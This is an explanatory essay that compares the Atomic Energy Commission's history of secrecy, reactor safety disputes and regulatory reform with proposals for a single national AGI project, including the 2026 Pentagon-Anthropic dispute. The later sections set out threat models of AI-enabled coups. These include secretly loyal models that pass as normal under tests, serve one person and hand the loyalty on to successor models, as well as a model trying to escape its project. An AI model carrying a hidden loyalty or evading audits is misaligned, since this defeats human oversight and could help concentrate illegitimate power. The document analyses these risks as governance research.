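| A better than even chance of success within five years | The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, with the new design |
| "By no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade | The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955 |
| An American effort would not deter the Russians from trying | The Soviet programme, already under way, continued |
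| Atomic bombs would be an adequate reply | The United States tested an atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as Hiroshima's in November 1952 |

The technical forecast was good, although the advisers could not have known which design would work. The statement about the Russians was too vague to score. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York described the overruled opposition as basically correct. He had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he was hardly biased against weapons work. The last row of the table supports him, because a delay would not have left the country defenceless. American restraint alone would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, but nobody tested Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a mutual pledge.

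### The Oppenheimer case

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had left the advisory committee the year before and was now a consultant. The charges covered his links to communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to remove the clearance, a day before it was due to expire. The majority cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and did not base its decision on his advice about the bomb.

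In *Oppenheimer*, Wellerstein (2022), a historian of nuclear secrecy, considers the affair a political attack on a man whom nobody seriously suspected of spying. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was by then the commission's chairman. Wellerstein writes that Strauss broke the commission's rules and probably the law. Oppenheimer could not see the classified evidence against him because he no longer had a clearance.

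But Wellerstein thinks Oppenheimer would probably have lost a fair hearing. Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers, and many of his relatives, friends and students had been communists or close to the party. This makes the case more worrying as a precedent, because few people have a spotless security record, and officials who want to punish a critic for their advice can cite a genuine security problem instead.

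In December 2022, 68 years later and long after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department annulled the decision because the commission had not followed its own procedures. As Wellerstein points out, the department did not find that Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance.

The effect on other advisers is hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave few records. When an MIT student tried to organise a protest in 1954, his professors told him to keep his head down, according to Wellerstein. Thousands of scientists still signed a petition against nuclear tests a few years later, but they did not need clearances to do so. Advisers who did need clearances now knew that unwelcome advice could later be listed among charges against them. The law protected their seats on the committee for six years, but not the clearances they needed to do the work.

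### One agency to promote and regulate reactors

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors and told the commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call these functions incompatible within one agency. Both were historians for the agency that later took over the commission's regulatory work.

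The conflict appeared within two years. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. Strauss had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission voted 3 to 1 to grant a construction permit, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before the reactor ran. It refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm outside the plant.

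Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish its safety experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The commission opposed both rules but accepted them because they were part of a bill it wanted, which would insure reactor owners.

A larger dispute followed over emergency cooling. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel gives off enough heat to melt the core, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs a new supply within about a minute. Experts had trusted the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to contain a meltdown. In 1967 a commission task force concluded that it might fail to do so in the much larger plants that utilities were ordering. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had designed almost entirely with simplified computer models.

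The commission nevertheless moved money from research on this problem to the breeder reactor, its favourite project. In small tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure forced about 90% of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests were weak evidence of how real plants would behave. But they showed that the computer models could be wrong. According to Walker and Wellock, the commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. Within months it issued interim safety rules, hoping to avoid delays to licences.

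The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, challenged the rules, and the commission agreed to national hearings. These began in January 1972 and took up 135 days. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton has since put online, describes what came out:

- The commission had cancelled tests at its Oak Ridge laboratory soon after fuel rods began to swell and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak.
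- Morris Rosen, a senior specialist, had warned before the rules came out that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors. He lost his post as the hearings began and moved to an advisory one.
- The manager of safety research in Idaho testified that headquarters had inhibited open discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports. He later lost his post too, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.
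- An Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

The chapter favours the campaigners, but the official history confirms that money was diverted, results were withheld and the commission's experts were split. The commission's lawyers also accidentally gave the campaigners a list of hints for witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy."

The final rules, issued in December 1973, were slightly stricter. During the hearings, the commission had told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and license 17 new plants. The relevant experiments at its large test reactor did not begin until 1978. They showed that emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted. The commission may therefore have been right that the plants were safe enough, but it did not know this when it licensed them, and it had cut some of the research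 that could have shown whether they were.

### Why Congress split the commission

The Joint Committee's staff had considered a separate regulator in the 1950s and advised against one, mainly because too few qualified people were available. By the early 1970s there were more experts, and critics compared the commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry complained that licences took too long. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Support for splitting the commission therefore came from people who wanted stricter regulation as well as people who wanted faster approvals.

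President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the AEC's two successors began work the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a research agency took the rest and soon became part of the new Energy Department. The Joint Committee, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had a similar conflict because it had pushed hard for more reactors. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

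### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the old commission had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a severe accident. No large power reactor had melted down, so he had no past cases to count. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the plan troubled Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety experts, who asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

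Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough for the team to estimate their rates. To use invented numbers, suppose a pipe breaks once in 2,000 years of reactor operation, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 50. That chain melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years (2,000 × 50). If the containment fails in a tenth of those cases, the chain causes a large release of radiation once in a million reactor-years. Adding up the rates for all the chains gives the total risk.

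Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one takes account of what has already gone wrong. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 900. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, for example, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables, and the fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

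The final study came out that October. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors, and found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The executive summary compared the risks of nuclear power with those of fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes, and concluded that nuclear power was far safer.

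### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so strongly that the new regulator ordered a review in 1977, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) lists on its title page both Herbert Kouts, who had run the old commission's safety research, and Frank von Hippel, a prominent critic of the industry. A group with such different members was unlikely to agree to attack the study or to whitewash it.

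The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, it was sure that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. The data were often thin, nobody could properly quantify failures with a shared cause, and some of the statistics were questionable. Such problems get worse when many estimates are multiplied together. If four numbers could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, and by a factor of 81 if all the errors point the same way.

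*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., was more favourable to the industry. It argued that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also found that the margins of error were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis's group also criticised the study's peer review and said the staff had ignored or evaded some of the critics' valid points. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. In a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the commission also said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

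### What Three Mile Island confirmed and refuted

Two months later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not clearly show this. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

The accident was evidence against the study's main estimate of one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the chance of a meltdown by that date was about 2.5% at the estimated rate, compared with about 39% if the true rate was one per 1,000. One accident cannot establish the rate, but this one was about 16 times as likely under the higher rate. The Lewis group had been right to say that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers.

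Other parts of the study were more accurate. It had given more weight to small leaks and human mistakes than to the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most, and the accident was a small leak made worse by mistakes. It had also predicted that most meltdowns would do little damage outside the plant. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Later studies found no increase in cancer nearby that they could attribute to the accident.

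The accident exposed weaknesses in the new regulator. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. During the crisis, the regulator's chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, until his staff worked out that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left their homes. Separating regulation from promotion had removed a conflict of interest, but the regulator had no system for learning from small failures until it set up an office for that after the accident.

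### What the monopoly achieved

The monopoly worked best where it controlled a physical material. Bomb fuel is hard to make and possible to count, and no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon. Knowledge was much harder to control. Secrecy may have slowed other countries, but it did not keep the technology American for long. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb before the 1946 Act was passed. The Act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

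The commission's safety record was far worse at its weapons plants than at commercial reactors. No accident at an American commercial reactor has been shown to have killed a member of the public through radiation. But in December 1949 the weapons plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living nearby learned of it only in 1986. Cleaning up Hanford and the other weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of this damage came from wartime haste and early ignorance, but the commission also judged the safety of its own weapons plants, without licences, public hearings or opponents entitled to see its documents.

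Civilian reactors had all of these, and most of the documents about them were not secret. This allowed Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who was new to reactor engineering, to expose the dispute over emergency cooling. Kendall told the hearing that the difficulty with the Oak Ridge scientists was "that they are not heard", and neither man claimed to know more than the commission's own experts.

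## Proposals for a single national AI project and the danger of concentrated power

Some people want the United States to build advanced AI as it once built nuclear weapons, through a single project under government control. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The government could test models without a company's permission, because it would own the models, employ the experts and hold the training records. But whoever controlled the government might control the most powerful AI in the country, with no rival able to stop them.

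### Three kinds of central control

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The plan was milder than the name suggests, since it proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority for their supplies, but not taking the companies over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted earlier in 2024 that the US government would end up running a national AGI project.

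A president might try to gain full control through the Defense Production Act. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, this law lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government's project took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the state would have a monopoly without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

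A milder version is a consortium, in which companies keep their laboratories and the government coordinates and protects them. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal proposes a public-private partnership to build AGI. It would expand the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that links 17 national laboratories with federal supercomputers and scientific data. The executive order behind the programme compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the programme has no means of combining the work of the big AI companies. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, takes its model from the programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The writer had taken part in a forecasting exercise that judged a second Manhattan Project unfeasible. Operation Warp Speed paid several companies to develop competing vaccines, so a close copy for AI would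 fund several competing projects rather than one.

The government can also leave the companies in private hands and direct what they do. The Trump administration did some of this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This kind of control seems the most likely to grow, because the government would not have to buy the companies and might not need a vote in Congress. The government built the wartime nuclear laboratories itself, whereas today's AI companies already have private shareholders, customers and thousands of staff.

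Some politicians want the state to own part of AI companies. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a tax that would give the public shares in these companies, and Trump had raised the idea of a partnership with them. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". A minority stake could bring in money, but it would not by itself let officials see how a company trains its models or block a release.

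### The case for one project

Supporters expect a single project to reduce racing, because a company that fears a rival's launch has a reason to cut its safety tests short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned model in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One equally careful project would have a 5% chance. The advantage is smaller if the five tend to make the same mistakes because they use similar methods. It disappears if a project without competitors becomes so careless that its risk matches that of the five together.

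China would still be racing to build advanced AI if Western companies merged their projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how a merger might affect that race. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A combined project with a longer lead could have room to slow down, but an openly national effort might also push China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know which effect would be larger. They are also unsure whether a merger would speed up American work, because pooled computing power would help but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would not.

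Security is a better argument for government help than for a merger. RAND has found that a developer may be unable to prevent a determined state from stealing a model's weights without government help. A single project would have fewer places to attack than five, but the government can protect several companies at once. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to share threat intelligence with willing AI companies, help them vet staff and strengthen the security of their data centres.

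A single project would also be easier to halt, since one order would cover everyone working on frontier models in the country. Today a president who wants to stop several companies must find a legal power that covers each of them. An American halt might still gain only a few months, because Chinese open-weight models are not far behind. Officials who had set up a project to win a race would also be reluctant to stop it, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission was reluctant to delay its reactors.

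The best argument that a single project would make alignment easier to judge is access to evidence. Its testers could read the training records, follow a model's behaviour from the start and compare failures across every system. AISI has no such access. But officials could get much of the same access by working inside private companies, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, and they would not depend on the success of the model they were judging.

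### How AI could remove an old check on power

Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guessed that it would be bad, because it would increase the danger of concentrated power. A few months later, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explained that danger in detail.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders, and other people to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

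A large conspiracy is therefore much easier to disrupt than a small one. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, independently of the others. With 10 helpers, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that nobody does. With 100 the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems that always obeyed could do the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, that last chance would rise to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence each other.

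Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. One is through AI workers that are openly loyal to a leader. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, removing people who might have refused an illegal order. Alignment tests would not necessarily prevent this, because a model that reliably obeys the leader who commissioned it does what its developer intends and could pass every test. Someone also has to make the political decision about whose instructions a model may follow.

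The loyalty could also be secret. A few engineers might train a model to appear to behave normally for everyone but serve one person when it mattered. If the model later helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. An auditor would have to find behaviour the model was hiding, which is also the hardest part of testing for misalignment. If a single project supplied the whole government, a hidden loyalty could reach every department. With several suppliers, it would affect only the systems that used the compromised company's models, and specialists elsewhere might notice it.

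In the third scenario, a few people have exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities. They might use AI to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into their opponents' computers. Davidson and colleagues consider gaps both between projects and within the leading one, where senior staff may use powerful models long before outsiders see them. If the best AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. A national monopoly would have no domestic competitor at the start, so only its internal rules would prevent its leaders from using the technology alone.

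According to Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in an established democracy. In a state-run project, all of these people could belong to one chain of command.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so this is a forecast based on how past coups worked and what AI might do. It depends on AI systems surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and government tests so far provide much more evidence about hacking than about those fields. It also depends on armies and ministries handing over a great deal of work to AI. Holding a city or arresting members of parliament still takes people, at least until capable military robots exist. These are good reasons to doubt that the danger is immediate,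 but weaker reasons to build a monopoly now, because it would be much harder to break up once it had the most capable AI.

### Losing the rival experts

A single project would also leave fewer people able to challenge its technical judgements. In June, for example, Anthropic could answer Amazon's warning about Fable 5 by running the same requests on other companies' models. An expert who leaves one laboratory today can work at another and criticise the first.

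In a national project, every expert would have the same employer and probably need the same security clearance. A researcher who lost that clearance might have nowhere else in the country to work on frontier models. Doubts within the Atomic Energy Commission about emergency cooling came to light only because outsiders exposed them.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a project give each approach to alignment its own research team, since nobody knows which will work. This would keep some variety in methods, but the teams would still share a budget and a director, and a team that thought the project should stop would be arguing against its own employer.

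### Private power and weak governments

Leaving AI to companies does not remove the danger of concentrated power. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. The coup report gives this view some support by including the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters. A chief executive, whom voters cannot remove, could also train a secretly loyal model.

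Others distrust the state more. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both central management and public ownership. He says people have called for political control of every major technology, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history does not show whether the calls were wrong each time, and the United States still controls nuclear materials very tightly.

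A more difficult reply is that a government too weak to understand AI cannot check the companies. Officials who cannot read training records will not find a secret loyalty in them. Courts and legislatures may also need capable AI of their own to keep up with companies that use it throughout their work. But a government can have skilled staff, computing power and access to models without becoming the only developer. It could give some of that expertise to Congress and the courts, so that the president's advisers are not the only officials who understand the systems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest working on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several, instead of pushing for a single project.

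### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested some of these arguments. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

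In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

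Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

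Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which included a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo.

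Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep frontier AI from the Pentagon. A company can veto how the state uses AI only if no competitor will take the contract. But the refusal did make the disagreement public. In a state-run project, an engineer with the same objection would probably have raised it in a classified meeting, and the public might not have heard about it.

### The technical evidence for the designation

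The Pentagon's formal case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who now also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do either, and the government did not rebut it. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to deliver a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael did not explain in the memo why those tests would fail to find a hidden fault.

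Michael's worry had some basis, since a supplier could hide a loyalty in a model before delivering it, and tests might miss it. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic in particular. In May, the government's lawyer had spoken of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

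The officials' conduct makes it hard to believe they feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly started to deploy it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

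| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

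Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair procedure. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else. The court in Washington had "no quarrel" with her reading of the 2010 law but held that the 2018 law was broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the company's technical evidence, the judges said that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever.

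That answer is correct about how models work, but it would apply to every AI supplier that trains its own models. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry group CCIA, makes a similar complaint that the ruling adds to the uncertainty for contractors.

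Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (see Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

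The courts have acted as a check, but slowly. Lin's ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement, and the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. At a hearing in May, two of its three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic could wait because it had many other customers. A small supplier that sold mainly to the military might have given in by the deadline.

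### Who should hold the veto

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that nobody elected Amodei. It also argues that a commander cannot be expected to call a company for permission during an attack. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed something similar in December 2025 for exceptions to the company's two limits. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either prohibited use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal.

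Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It claimed only that it knew from testing how Claude could fail, and that it should be free to refuse to supply a product for uses it considered unsafe. If the Pentagon found this unacceptable, it could buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help with the change.

Both sides are partly right. A company should not be able to switch off a weapon system because it dislikes a war, and Anthropic did not have that power. But under "all lawful uses", the executive branch decides what is lawful, often in secret. If Parnell was right that the Pentagon did not want either use, Congress could prohibit both. The limit would then come from elected representatives and apply to every supplier, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

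The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their missions depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.

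The ban on disabling systems is reasonable, and it also guards against company leaders who want to use their models to seize power. The words "prevent use" are harder to interpret. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, but an official might argue that a contract enforceable in court prevents use. A model trained to refuse certain orders might also break the rule. Yet if AI replaces soldiers and officials, a model's refusal to help with a coup is one of the few protections left. The memorandum requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, so it could be compatible with refusing to help with an unlawful order, but it does not settle who decides in a disputed case.

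The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and makes commanders responsible for obeying these rules. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and part of its guidance is in a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC objects that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). The memorandum's instruction to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in any one of them less dangerous, a safeguard that a single national project would remove.

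### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create a single project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. They draw on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Four of them would govern daily decisions inside the project:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and dissent | Technical teams report dangerous capabilities, and staff can object anonymously | Project leaders, or Congress if it also receives the reports |
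| Pauses | Work stops at set levels of risk, and both staff and leaders can call a halt | The board |
| Board | Technical experts approve or refuse new training runs and wider powers for AI systems | Congress and the courts |
| Audit | Separate teams check how managers handle risk and estimate the chance of catastrophe | The board, if the auditors report to it directly |

Teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI tested its models after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. A larger factor allows a model to change more between tests. If effective compute grew 10,000-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger 13 rounds of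 tests, Anthropic's 6 and Google DeepMind's 5 (2¹³, 4⁶ and 6⁵ are the highest powers below 10,000).

Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. That speed would help if a model tried to escape, but not if the person receiving the warning wanted to ignore it.

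For such cases, the plan includes a dissent procedure that must end in a decision. A representative would argue the case for a worried employee, whose name would stay secret. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, since current law sets the harder test of a "substantial and specific danger". These protections are worth having, but a project director who controls security clearances may be able to silence critics without dismissing them.

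Most of the plan depends on the board. Congress would give the board the legal power to refuse a training run, a power that no American body judging AI safety has today. But if the president could dismiss its members at will, the board would be no better protected than the vaccine committee whose 17 members the health secretary replaced in 2025. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the project could not spend money on a training run without the board's written approval. Government auditors and Congress could then find a breach in the accounts, even if they could not judge the model.

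One of the other features is a division that would study foreign AI programmes and prepare contingency plans for an "internal power grab", though it would belong to the organisation whose leaders might attempt one. Another is research into ways of verifying an international agreement, perhaps with controls built into AI chips. Foreign governments would have a strong interest in enforcing this safeguard, because they would suffer if the project cheated. The seventh feature would limit how much research the project hands over to AI, and again relies on the board.

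Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They also recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that independent teams check the systems for secret loyalties, and that armed forces buy from several developers. A single national project could build systems that refuse and have them checked for secret loyalties, but it would choose the teams that did the checking, and the armed forces would have only one developer to buy from.

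Sharing a project between countries would give each government a reason to watch the others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. A president could not quietly remove inspectors that another member had appointed. But the members would have to agree on who could use the AI and what counted as a reason to stop, and the country hosting the data centres might still seize them. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

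A private company can get outside enforcement more easily than the staff of a state project can. Anthropic had lawyers, money and a legal right to sue, and its case put Michael's memo and emails on the public record. The director of a government project could resign in protest but could hardly sue the president over a training run. Congress would have to write a right to sue for the board and a few outside inspectors into the law creating the project, because the project's leaders would have little reason to accept it later.
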